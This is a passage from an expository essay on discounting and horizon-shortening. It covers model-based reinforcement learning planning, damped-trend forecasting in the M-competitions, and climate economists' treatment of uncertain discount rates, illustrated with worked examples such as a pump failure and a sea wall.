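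Arumugam and colleagues also got the benefit without discounting, by having the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random. This makes it harder to tailor a policy to quirks of the model. Some randomness helped, and the best amount fell as the data grew, nearly mirroring the results for the discount factor. So the gain seems to come from keeping the planner from relying too heavily on the model, and giving late outcomes less weight is only one way to do that.

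Another way is to improve the model by shrinkage. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) does this for an agent that faces a series of related tasks, mixing the transition probabilities estimated from the current task with the average over related tasks. After many tasks, its formula gives m samples from the current task a weight of m/(m + 1/σ²), where σ is the most by which any transition probability differs from the average. This is the insurers' credibility formula with K = 1/σ². If σ is 0.2, five samples get a weight of 5/30, or 17%.

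In a ten-state environment, giving more weight to the average lowered the planning loss and raised the best planning factor. The agent could look further ahead because its estimates for poorly known transitions came from a sensible base rate. But Khetarpal and colleagues used the true average, and a wrong one could have made the plans worse.

The low discount factors in these experiments are also partly due to the environments. When each action leads at random to one of half the states, an early choice soon stops mattering, so ignoring its late effects loses little value. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the 2015 bound loose because it ignores such structure. Their own bound depends on how much actions change the next state and how much the best achievable value differs between states. If either quantity is small, planning with a short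 horizon loses little. Jiang, Singh and Tewari had earlier taken a similar approach for accurate models in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Irreversible harm is the opposite case, because one action can lead to an inescapable state that is far worse than the others.

A designer who cannot work out the best discount factor in advance can estimate it by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the policy in a model built from the third. This came close to the best fixed factor at every data size, while a fixed factor of 0.3 did badly with plenty of data and 0.99 with little. They warn that a small validation set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

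### A large loss at step 50

All these results concern average return. The theorem also assumes that rewards are never negative, so the worst event it covers is a step with zero reward.

Suppose a program running a chemical plant can service a pump now, for a profit of 10, or skip the service and make 20. If it skips, nothing unusual happens for 49 steps, then at step 50 the pump bursts at a cost of 1,000. The program's model predicts all of this exactly.

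| Planning factor | Weighted cost of the burst | Value of skipping | Value of servicing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 605 | −585 | 10 | Service |
| 0.95 | 77 | −57 | 10 | Service |
| 0.92 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 10 | Service |
| 0.91 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10 | Skip |
| 0.90 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 10 | Skip |

The decision changes at a discount factor of about 0.912, where the burst's discounted cost, 1,000 × γ^50, equals the 10 units that skipping saves. At a factor of 0.9, the burst would have to cost more than 1,940 to change the decision. At 0.65, the top of the range that worked best in the random environments, it would have to cost about 23 billion.

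The theorem gives no useful bound here. An analyst could make every reward non-negative by adding 1,000 to each, but that would raise R to 1,020. With a discount factor of 0.9 for planning and 0.99 for scoring, the first term of the bound would then allow a loss of 91,800, nearly a hundred times the loss from the burst.

If the pump instead had a 1% chance of bursting at a cost of 100,000, the expected loss would be the same, and so would the factor at which the choice flips. But a record of 50 unserviced pumps has a 61% chance of containing no burst. A model built by counting would then give a burst zero probability, and no planning factor would change the choice. Cross-validation would not help, since the validation data would contain no burst either. According to the theory, the planning factor should be low when data is scarce, which is also when rare disasters are most likely to be missing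 from the model.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which moderate discounting is worse than either extreme. The left branch of its "hazard fork" pays 10 at once. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². Without a discount, the right branch is worth 0 and the agent goes left. For discount factors between about 0.28 and 0.72, the right branch is worth more than 10 and the agent goes right. Below 0.28 the agent goes left again, because the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily. An analyst who lowers the factor a little to be cautious can therefore choose worse than one who ignores the future almost completely.

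A low discount factor can also make an agent miss later benefits. Samiei and colleagues describe another fork where the agent can take a reward of 10 now or wait for 200. It takes the 10 at a factor of 0.4 and waits at 0.5. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses a small grid where the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches a goal, but only 0.5 for each step spent standing in a puddle. Below a factor of about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle for the whole run and receives a total penalty of 11, compared with 6.5 for walking to the goal.

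Discounting weighs against gathering information, as it does against prevention, because the losses come before the benefits. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) studied agents that can run tests before making a decision. In one task, the agent must identify which of four conditions is present. Each test subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and is right 80% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 50. They compared an ordinary planner with one that is also rewarded for reducing its uncertainty.

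| Planning factor | Tests run, with information reward | Correct, with information reward | Correct, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.7 | 97.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 89.2% | 88.2% |
| 0.90 | 5.8 | 86.4% | 88.0% |

A discount factor of 0.95 removed nearly all of the advantage, even though both agents had an exact model, so the discount had no error to correct. In a second task, the agent could inspect four options, at 0.5 each, before choosing one. The information-seeking agent found the best option 86.2% of the time without a discount and 60.4% of the time with a discount factor of 0.95.

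A simple explanation for why discounting discourages testing is that each test delays the final payoff. If the agent expects to earn about 8 from choosing now, a one-step delay at a discount factor of 0.95 reduces that by 0.4, which nearly doubles what it loses by inspecting. Cooper and Velasquez instead explain that discounting shortens the effective horizon below the number of tests the agent needs, but at 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, about twice the number of tests in the first task. Pilot studies and safety monitoring also delay the payoff, and planners would use them to get a better model.

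### Ending simulated runs where models disagree

A discount lowers the weight of step 50 by the same amount whether the model is poor or excellent at that point. Engineers may know well how a corroding pump fails after fifty steps, yet have no idea how a new control program will behave after two. Several methods therefore measure or estimate the model's error and use it to set how far ahead to simulate.

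*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), an early example, learns from experience how much model error builds up around each state and sets a separate planning horizon for each state accordingly. Most later systems use an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task with different random starts or samples of the data. The models' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), a simulated run, or rollout, continues only while the estimated uncertainty stays below a threshold. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tracks how much model error has corrupted the rollout so far. It separates this error from the environment's own randomness, which is no reason to distrust a model.

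Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a model of a four-legged robot's movements that made five predictions at each step. They stopped each training rollout once the five predictions diverged too much, so rollouts were short at first and grew longer as the model improved.

| Training rollouts | Error at 32 steps | Error at 160 steps | Simulated steps in training |
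|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Until predictions diverge | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Fixed short rollouts gave the most accurate predictions at 32 steps but the least accurate at 160. The adaptive method was the most accurate at 160 steps and needed 72% less simulation than fixed rollouts of 32 steps.

Models trained on the same records can make the same mistake, and disagreement between them won't reveal it. If no pump burst in the data, all the models may predict that skipping the service is safe. Their agreement would look like confidence, so a threshold on disagreement would let the rollout continue past step 50 with no burst predicted.

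### A value estimate at the end of a short run

Stopping a rollout also raises the question of what to assume about everything after it. Counting later rewards as zero would turn the stopping point into a cut-off. Reinforcement learning programs commonly distinguish termination, after which there really are no more rewards, from truncation, where only the simulation stops. This is the same difference as between a survival probability and distrust of a projection. After truncation, the planner adds a terminal value, an estimate of all the rewards that will follow from the last simulated state:

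score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

The r terms are the simulated rewards, H is the number of simulated steps, and V(s_H) is the terminal value. Agents usually learn V from past experience. V plays the same role in a rollout as the base rate does in the shrinkage formula.

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) explains that with an exact terminal value, even one step of simulation gives the best policy, provided no further constraints apply beyond the horizon. If the value is only roughly right, a few simulated steps correct much of the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts two planning systems, PETS and TD-MPC2. PETS has no terminal value, so it must simulate far ahead to include a distant reward, and its errors accumulate. TD-MPC2 can stop early because it has a terminal value.

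Recent systems apply the idea to physical control. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a controller for heating and cooling in buildings that simulates six steps, adds a learned terminal value, carries out the first action, then plans again. For off-road driving, *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) uses learned values at every point along a simulated path as well as at its end.

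In the pump example, suppose the program simulates five steps at a discount factor of 0.99. If its learned value V for an unserviced pump at step 5 is −636, it discounts this to −605 and services the pump, as it would after simulating all fifty steps. But V depends on the discount factor used to learn it. At 0.9, the same pump at step 5 would be worth only −8.7, and the program would skip the service. A program that has never encountered a burst also has nothing from which to learn a negative value.

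An error in the value estimate V matters most when the rollout is short. With a discount factor of 0.99, 95% of the error reaches the score in a 5-step rollout, 53% in a 64-step rollout and less than 1% in a 512-step rollout. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) found that this can make short rollouts much worse than long ones. The agent in that study learned from a fixed set of recordings and could not try actions out. Under those conditions, V tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions, so the agent picks them.

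Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 models and ended each rollout when disagreement among the models exceeded a threshold. Their most permissive threshold, the highest disagreement found anywhere in the recordings, often allowed rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and gave an average score of 80.1 on twelve data sets of simulated walking and running robots. With a stricter threshold, which 10% of the recorded steps exceeded, the average score was 22.5. Ending rollouts sooner replaced fairly accurate predictions with a value estimate that was far too optimistic, so it did not make the agent more cautious.

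Other methods sometimes outperform this approach. The best competing method scored 83.6 on the same data sets. In a set of maze tasks, where the recordings covered few of the possible situations, the best model-based competitor scored 64.9, while this approach scored 28.8. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each data set by checking scores in the real environment, which is common practice in this field but impossible for anyone projecting the effects of a policy in year 60.

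Some planners lower their estimate of a plan's value when they are unsure of it. In *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a robot's planner subtracts a penalty from the terminal value when several estimates of it disagree. If the estimates for an unserviced pump disagree, this penalty makes skipping the service less attractive, whereas discounting the risk of a burst because it is uncertain makes skipping more attractive. The penalty can be too large. When Ni and colleagues applied one to simulated rewards, small penalties left the average score near 80, but the largest reduced it to 57.4.

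## Damped trends in statistical forecasting

Most of the planning experiments were run in computer simulations, but forecasters of sales, stocks and economic statistics have tested an exponential confidence factor on thousands of real series. Their method, the damped trend, gives the current trend a little less weight with each step ahead. On average it is more accurate than a straight-line projection over horizons of a few months or years, but it badly underestimates a trend that continues for decades.

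The damped trend method grew out of Gardner's concern, as an analyst for the US Navy, that forecasts of demand for repair parts were too high, which usually leads to excess stock. A standard tool for such forecasts was Charles Holt's method from the 1950s, which assumes that the current trend will continue in a straight line.

### From a straight line to a leveling curve

Holt's method keeps track of two numbers. The level, L, is a smoothed estimate of where the series stands now, and the trend, T, is a smoothed estimate of how much it changes per period. The forecast for h steps ahead is L + h × T. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping factor f, normally between 0 and 1:

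forecast = L + (f + f² + … + f^h) × T

At f = 1 this is Holt's method. At f = 0 the trend drops out and the forecast is L at every horizon.

When a new observation X arrives, the forecaster updates the level and then the trend, where L′ and T′ are the previous values:

L = αX + (1 − α)(L′ + fT′)

T = β(L − L′) + (1 − β)fT′

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1 and determine how strongly the estimates react to new data.

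Suppose demand for a part has a level of 100 and a trend of 10 a month, with f = 0.9 and both weights at 0.5. The method expects 100 + 0.9 × 10, or 109, for the next month. Actual demand is 113, so the new level is halfway between, at 111. The level has risen by 11 and the damped old trend was 9, so the new trend is their average, 10. The method now expects 120, but demand is 116. The level becomes 118 and the trend falls to 8. From there, the forecasts are:

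| Months ahead | Straight line | Damped, f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 125.2 |
| 2 | 134 | 131.7 |
| 3 | 142 | 137.5 |
| 10 | 198 | 164.9 |
| 50 | 518 | 189.6 |

The powers of f add up to at most f/(1 − f), which is 9 when f = 0.9, so the damped forecast can never exceed 118 + 9 × 8 = 190.

The damping factor applies to each future change, not to the current level. If the forecaster instead multiplied the whole straight-line forecast for month 50 by 0.9^50, the result would be about 3 parts, for an item that now sells 118 a month. The damped trend avoids this because it shrinks the forecast towards no further change, which is a sensible default when the forecaster distrusts the trend.

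### Results in the M-competitions

The M-competitions are contests in which forecasters see the early part of many real series and predict the part the organizers held back. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran the first with 1,001 series of company and industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. Gardner and McKenzie later ran Holt's method and their own on the same series. The table shows the errors as percentages of the actual values.

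| Steps ahead | Damped, mean | Straight line, mean | Damped, median | Straight line, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13.0 |
| All | 16.2 | 18.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Damping made little difference one or two steps ahead but cut the mean error by an eighth at 18 steps. Median errors differed less, so much of the gain came from avoiding very large errors. But in a subset of 111 series, the damped method had the higher median error at 18 steps, 15.5% against 13.6%.

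A "step" is a year, a quarter or a month, depending on the series. The contest tested forecasts up to 6 steps ahead for yearly series, 8 for quarterly series and 18 for monthly series, so all the results beyond 8 steps come from monthly data, and the longest test covered six years. Gardner and McKenzie themselves thought it a matter of opinion whether such forecasts had any practical value beyond about 12 steps.

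Another method in the contest, by Rudolf Lewandowski, damped the trend in every series, and more strongly when the data were noisy. It generally had the best median error but a poor mean, because it made some extremely large errors. Its long-range forecasts were well below the actual values for series with strong trends. Gardner and McKenzie instead estimated f from the data. In the subset of 111, their method damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20% of the yearly ones, most of which had strong trends. On the yearly series it was about as accurate as Holt's.

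Later contests supported some form of damping. The best method in the third competition, M3, was Theta. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, explain it as simple smoothing plus half the slope of a line fitted to the series, and they put "dampen trends" first among their five principles for economic forecasting. Gardner (2006), in *Exponential smoothing*, compared damping every series with a procedure that picks a model for each one. Damping was more accurate at every horizon on the yearly M3 series, but the two approaches differed little overall on the monthly series.

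The damped trend is no longer the standard that new forecasting methods have to beat. The fourth competition, which used 100,000 series, had a benchmark that averaged three forecasts: one with no trend, one from Holt's method and one with a damped trend. According to *The M4 Competition*, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning had an error nearly 10% lower than that benchmark. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) used simulated data to compare the same benchmark with Google's TimesFM-3, a model pretrained on many other series. TimesFM-3 was more accurate in all 29 comparisons that showed a statistically significant difference. The benchmark did poorly partly because the seasonal pattern changed, which is unrelated to damping. Two other recent pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TiRex, did not clearly beat AutoARIMA, an older automatic method.

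Better models can also flatten a trend without an explicit damping factor. In *Time series saliency maps* (2025), an earlier version of TimesFM predicted the seasonal pattern of an exponentially growing series fairly well but underestimated the growth at long horizons. The example covers only one series, and the result may not hold for newer versions.

### The damping factor as a survival probability

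*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) interprets f as the probability that the current trend continues into each new period. If the trend stops, the series either stays flat or starts a new trend that averages zero. The current trend affects step 5 only if it lasts through all five periods, which has probability f^5, so the expected change at that step is f^5 × T. Adding up the expected changes gives the damped forecast.

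The factor is therefore a survival probability, and multiplying by it is correct if growth averages zero after the trend ends. This is often roughly true of sales.

The data can also contradict the forecaster's choice of f. Software tries many values and keeps the one that would have given the smallest squared errors one step ahead. On the 3,003 series of M3, this procedure chose some damping in 84% of cases when the starting trend came from the first five observations, and in 70% when it came from the whole fitting period. Among the yearly series, the share fell from 71% to 57%. So for many yearly series, whether the software expected the trend to last depended on a technical choice about how to estimate the starting trend.

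Business forecasters soon learn how wrong they were and can correct course. Gardner's review describes a simulation of a Navy distribution system with more than 50,000 items, based on nine years of real demand. At any level of spending on stock, damped forecasts led to shorter delays in filling back orders than Holt's method or two methods with no trend. If a damped forecast is too low, the next month's demand raises the estimated level of demand, and the manager orders more.

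### Trends that continue

Suppose the highest tide of the year at a port rises by 1 centimeter a year and will go on doing so. An engineer who knows the current level and trend exactly, but damps the trend, would forecast these rises:

| Damping factor | 1 year | 6 years | 18 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9 cm | 4.2 cm | 7.6 cm | 9.0 cm |
| 0.95 | 0.95 cm | 5.0 cm | 11.5 cm | 17.5 cm |
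| 0.98 | 0.98 cm | 5.6 cm | 14.9 cm | 31.2 cm |
| 1 (no damping) | 1 cm | 6 cm | 18 cm | 50 cm |

At f = 0.9, the forecast for year 50 includes only 9 of the 50 centimeters of rise. If the city builds its sea wall 20 centimeters above today's highest tide, the forecast implies that the wall will be high enough forever, but the highest tide will pass it after year 20. Extending the forecast to 500 years would not help, because the predicted rise never exceeds 9 centimeters.

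Annual updates would partly correct the forecast, since each would start from a higher level. This is enough for a stock manager who can order again next month, but a city that builds a wall once has to rely on the first forecast. The more expensive mistake also differs. The Navy worried about forecasts that were too high and left it with unused parts, whereas the port would lose more from a forecast that was too low.

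Castle and colleagues' simulations show the same weakness over just six years. One of their methods halves the average past growth rate, and its average error rose from 13.0% to 16.6% when they raised the typical growth of the simulated series from 1% to 5% a year. The error of a more flexible method, which combines three forecasts and then re-estimates the result, rose only from 13.0% to 14.7%.

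### Why short horizons do not reveal the error

The procedure for choosing f uses only forecasts one step ahead. At the port, forecasts with f = 0.98 and f = 1 differ by 0.02 centimeters after one year and by 19 centimeters after fifty. Ordinary variation in the tides would easily hide the first difference. *7.2 Trend methods*, part of an online forecasting textbook, notes that values close to 1 are indistinguishable from no damping, and usually limits f to between 0.8 and 0.98. Within that range, if the trend holds perfectly steady, a damped forecast falls at least 19 centimeters short of the 50-centimeter rise over fifty years.

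A longer record helps less than one might expect. If a trend has a 2% chance of ending each year, it still has a 67% chance of lasting twenty years. Twenty years of steady growth are therefore equally weak evidence that the trend will never end and that it will end within the next fifty years.

Contests over short horizons also can't show which way of reducing a trend is right in the long run. For a trend of 1 unit a step, damping with f = 0.9 and halving the trend, as Theta does, give almost the same change after 12 steps, 6.5 and 6 units. After 50 steps they give 9 and 25. A method could win at 12 months with either curve, so its score wouldn't help a planner choose between them for a sea wall.

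Damping could win a forecasting contest even over fifty steps and still miss the most dangerous series. Suppose that nine trends in ten stop immediately and the tenth continues at 1 unit a step. After 50 steps, the straight line is wrong by 50 units for the nine and right for the tenth, an average error of 45. Damping with f = 0.9 is wrong by 9 units for the nine and 41 for the tenth, an average of about 12. But if the tenth series measures a growing danger, average error is the wrong measure for choosing a forecast. A planner would do better to keep both forecasts and ask what happens if the trend continues and how likely that is.

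The answer has to come from outside the short record, from knowledge of what drives the trend or from similar series with longer histories. Gardner's review gives the example of 261 telecommunications series that had little structure apart from consistent downward trends. The best choice for them was Robust Trend, a method that projects a trend without damping it. Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998), in *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, used these series to check whether the conclusions of the first M-competition held for a different kind of data.

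## Climate economics: what follows when the discount rate is uncertain

A short record can't distinguish a damping factor of 0.98 from 1, yet the two give very different forecasts after fifty years. Climate economists have the same problem with the discount rate over centuries. One approach is to calculate the weight each plausible rate gives to a future date, then average those weights. This gives the distant future far more weight than the average rate would. The same arithmetic applies to a confidence factor whose rate of decline is a guess, but some of the economists' conclusions don't.

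### The discount rate and the final year

Carbon dioxide released today will do damage for centuries. To compare that damage with the cost of cutting emissions now, economists convert each year's damage into a present value and add up the years their model covers. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $1 of damage in the first year, and the damage grows by 1% a year along with the economy. The total is then:

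| Discount rate | Model stops after 100 years | Model stops after 300 years | Model never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 3% | $43 | $50 | $50 |
| 2% | $63 | $95 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $300 | No limit |

The final year barely affects the total at a 5% discount rate but determines it at 1%. *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) points out that one can support almost any answer to a climate policy question by choosing a suitable discount rate. It adds that no theory justifies projecting past returns on capital into the distant future.

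### Averaging the factors

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, treats the discount rate as unknown. Over the next century, a technology nobody can imagine today might bring very fast growth, or progress might be disappointingly slow and the world crowded and polluted. These futures imply very different returns on capital, and people must decide what to do about emissions before they know which will happen.

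Give each possible future j a probability p_j and a discount rate r_j. (Weitzman lets each rate vary over time as long as it settles down eventually, but constant rates are simpler.) In future j, a dollar at time t is worth e^(−r_j t) today. Its value before anyone knows the future is the average of these factors:

A(t) = Σ p_j e^(−r_j t)

The discount rate at time t is the proportional speed at which A(t) falls:

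R(t) = −A′(t)/A(t) = Σ w_j(t) r_j, with w_j(t) = p_j e^(−r_j t) / A(t)

R(t) is therefore an average of the possible rates, but the weights w_j change with time. If r₁ is the lowest rate, the weight of any other future relative to it is

w_j(t)/w₁(t) = (p_j/p₁) e^(−(r_j − r₁)t)

This ratio shrinks to zero, so the discount rate R(t) approaches r₁. If the possible rates are constant over time, R(t) falls continuously toward r₁ at a speed equal to their weighted variance, which means it falls faster the more they differ.

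Suppose the rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability:

| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Average factor | Equivalent steady rate | Factor at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.80% | 0.741 |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.13% | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0067 | 0.187 | 1.67% | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.35% | 0.0025 |

At 200 years the average discount factor is 0.068, which is 27 times the factor at the average rate of 3%. Almost all of it comes from the 1% case. A steady rate of 1.35% would give the same factor. That rate is above 1% because it covers all 200 years, including the early ones when the 5% case still mattered. From year 200 to year 201, the average factor falls by only 1.00%.

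Weitzman was partly responding to a common unease about constant discount rates. At 3%, a catastrophe in 400 years counts only a twentieth as much as the same catastrophe in 300 years, though few people see much difference between them. With the two possible rates, the later catastrophe counts 37% as much as the earlier one.

Uncertainty about the discount rate also makes the choice of the model's final year more important. If the yearly loss is constant, stopping at year 125 leaves out 2% of the discounted total when the rate is known to be 3%, but 24% when the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%.

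The result holds only if the project is small compared with the world economy, its payoff is unrelated to which future occurs, and the uncertainty about rates lasts. If rates return very slowly to a known average, Weitzman expects the result to hold for distant centuries but not for distant millennia.

### Gollier's opposite result

Christian Gollier reached the opposite conclusion by converting everything into its value at the later date. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to $7.39 at 1% and to $22,026 at 5%, an average of $11,017. Gollier reasoned that a public project should match that average, which requires a steady return of 4.65%. Under this rule, the discount rate rises with the time horizon, towards the highest possible rate.

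If a project would prevent $1 million of damage in 200 years, Weitzman's rule justifies spending up to about $67,700 on it today, while Gollier's justifies only about $91.

Economists named this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, and the two later worked on it together. Both rules treat an extra dollar as equally valuable in every future. But if capital earns 5% for 200 years, people will be immensely rich and an extra dollar will hardly matter to them. In Gollier and Weitzman's model, people plan their spending as well as they can once they know the return on capital. In each future i, they are then indifferent between spending a little more now and investing it until time t:

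u₀ᵢ = u_tᵢ × e^(r_i t)

Here u₀ᵢ and u_tᵢ are the gains in well-being from an extra dollar now and at time t. A project that costs δ now and pays ε at time t is worthwhile if its expected gain in well-being is at least as large as its expected loss:

ε × Σ p_i u_tᵢ ≥ δ × Σ p_i u₀ᵢ

Using the first equation to eliminate u_t gives Weitzman's formula with adjusted probabilities, and eliminating u₀ gives Gollier's. Both come from the same inequality, so they must give the same discount rate. This rate falls towards the lowest possible rate as the time horizon lengthens.

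The calculation is simple if well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a special case in which people spend the same amount now whatever the return on capital. After 200 years, people in the 5% future consume nearly 3,000 times as much as people in the 1% future, so an extra dollar is worth about a three-thousandth as much to them. Adjusting for this cuts the weight of the 5% future in Gollier's average from 50% to 0.03%. The required payoff drops from $11,017 per dollar to $14.77, and 1/14.77 is 0.068, which equals Weitzman's factor.

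The resolution depends on a simple model in which the return on capital becomes known right after the decision and then never changes. Gollier and Weitzman defend the model for its clarity rather than its realism, and they do not present it as definitive.

### Averaging over an unknown hazard rate

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied the same averaging to rewards that might never arrive. When the hazard rate λ is unknown, the chance that a reward survives to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over the possible values of λ. Suppose their probability density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has an average of k and makes low hazard rates more likely than high ones. Integrating over all λ from zero upwards gives:

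s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

Under hyperbolic discounting, with an uncertain hazard rate that averages 3% a year, the chance of surviving to year 200 is 1/7, or 14%, compared with 0.25% if the rate were known to be 3%.

The hazard rate implied by this formula is k/(1 + kt), which falls from 3% at the start to 0.43% in year 200. The implied rate falls even though the actual hazard rate, λ, is constant, because surviving for 200 years is evidence that λ was low all along.

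Fedus and colleagues illustrate the effect with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million now. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, since a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one more day.

Cavatorta and Groom (2019) similarly treat a promise's lack of credibility as a rate of decay separate from time preference. They find that the effective discount rate declines as the wait for the payoff gets longer.

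### A confidence factor with a guessed decay rate

The same averaging applies to confidence. In the sixty-year example, a yearly factor of 0.95 made the late harm count less than the early harms, and 0.99 made it count far more. An analyst who thinks the two factors equally likely should average the results, so that the late harm counts as 29.7 and the early harms as 8.5. Using the middle factor of 0.97 would have given the late harm only 16.1.

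This largely removes the need to choose between 0.95 and 0.96, a choice that previously decided the ranking. The late harm ranks higher as long as the analyst gives 0.99 at least a 6.3% chance of being right.

Even with an averaged confidence, the projection still needs to be shrunk toward the base rate. The average confidence for year 60 is 0.297. With a projected risk of 30% and a base rate of 10%, shrinkage gives 0.297 × 30% + 0.703 × 10%, or 15.9%, while multiplying the projected risk by the average confidence alone gives 8.9%.

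Gollier's objection has no counterpart here, because nobody can invest confidence and earn interest on it. But the condition that the payoff be unrelated to the rate still matters. Suppose the simulation stays reliable only if society changes slowly, and the late harm is 20 units under slow change and 180 under rapid change. The average harm is still 100, but the average discounted harm drops from 29.7 to 9.6, because confidence is low exactly when the harm is large, so the discount removes most of the harm in the worst cases.

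The conclusion about the lowest rate is also less useful when the discount is for confidence. If an analyst gives a 99% chance to a decay rate of 5% and a 1% chance to no decay at all, the average factor for year 200 is about 0.01. That is about 220 times the factor at 5%, and more than 99% of it comes from the no-decay case. The weight of the distant future then depends on a guess about how slowly confidence could decay, which is hard to test.

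The result also depends on how the discount factor declines over time. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* considers factors of the form 1/(1 + ht), where h is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 3%. For very distant dates, the equivalent h approaches the harmonic mean, about 1.64%, rather than the lowest value. All three possibilities continue to matter because these factors decline more slowly than exponentials.

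### Risk that does not grow steadily

Financial analysts often handle risk by raising the discount rate. If safe investments earn 2%, they might discount a risky project at 4% or 6%. Robichek and Myers (1966) warned in *Conceptual Problems in the Use of Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates* that this combines time and risk, which are separate, into a single number. A constant risk-adjusted rate is right only if uncertainty resolves at a constant rate.

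The alternative is to make the two adjustments separately, using certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that people would accept in place of a risky one. If this is a fraction α_t of the expected payoff C_t, and i is the interest rate on safe investments:

value = α_t × C_t / (1 + i)^t

Discounting at a risk-adjusted rate k instead gives C_t / (1 + k)^t. The two methods give the same value at every date only if α_t = [(1 + i)/(1 + k)]^t, so the deduction for risk must compound every year.

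Suppose a test next year will settle whether a new type of flood barrier works. The expected payoff is 100, and people would accept a sure 80 instead. The test leaves no uncertainty, so the 20% deduction for risk should be the same whether the payoff comes in year 10 or year 50. Discounting 80 at a safe rate of 2% gives a value today of 65.6 for year 10 and 29.7 for year 50. Discounting 100 at a risk-adjusted rate of 4.3% also gives 65.6 for year 10 but only 12.2 for year 50, because it repeats the 20% deduction every ten years.

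In *The Conditional Validity of Risk-Adjusted Discounting*, Halliwell shows that a single discount rate is correct for a share whose expected dividends and their uncertainty both grow exponentially. Halliwell complains that people mistake this special case for the general rule.

Allowing for risk should lower the discount rate for harms, not raise it. People buy insurance even though it costs more than their expected loss, because they want to avoid the risk. If they would pay 120 to avoid a risky harm with an expected size of 100, α is 1.2, and the matching discount rate is below the safe rate.

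Like α_t, a confidence factor can have a separate value for each date and need not decline steadily. But α_t only expresses how people feel about risk, so an analyst should first shrink the projection towards the base rate and then apply α_t.

Freeman and Groom accept certainty equivalents as an alternative, but for ordinary British projects they recommend adding one percentage point to the discount rate for risk, however far off the benefit is. This deducts about 25% from a benefit in year 30 and 62% from one in year 100. They recommend a flat addition because estimating a separate risk premium would be too much work for most projects. For irreversible losses such as extinction, they prefer real options methods, which put a value on keeping choices open.

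### Extreme outcomes that dominate the sum

In 2009 Weitzman turned from the discount rate to the damage, and argued that unlikely extremes could outweigh everything else in a climate estimate. His argument begins with a lack of data, which makes extreme results more probable, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. If someone knows the average and the spread of a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they know the average but have to estimate the spread from four observations, the chance of exceeding five estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 270.

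The argument also depends on how bad the extremes are. In a standard economic formula, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If the tail is fat enough, the probability of ruin shrinks more slowly than the harm grows, and the expected loss is infinite. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the worst case, but the answer then depends on the cap. If ordinary damage counts as 1 and a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a cap of 100 adds 0.1 to the expected loss and a cap of 10,000 adds 10.

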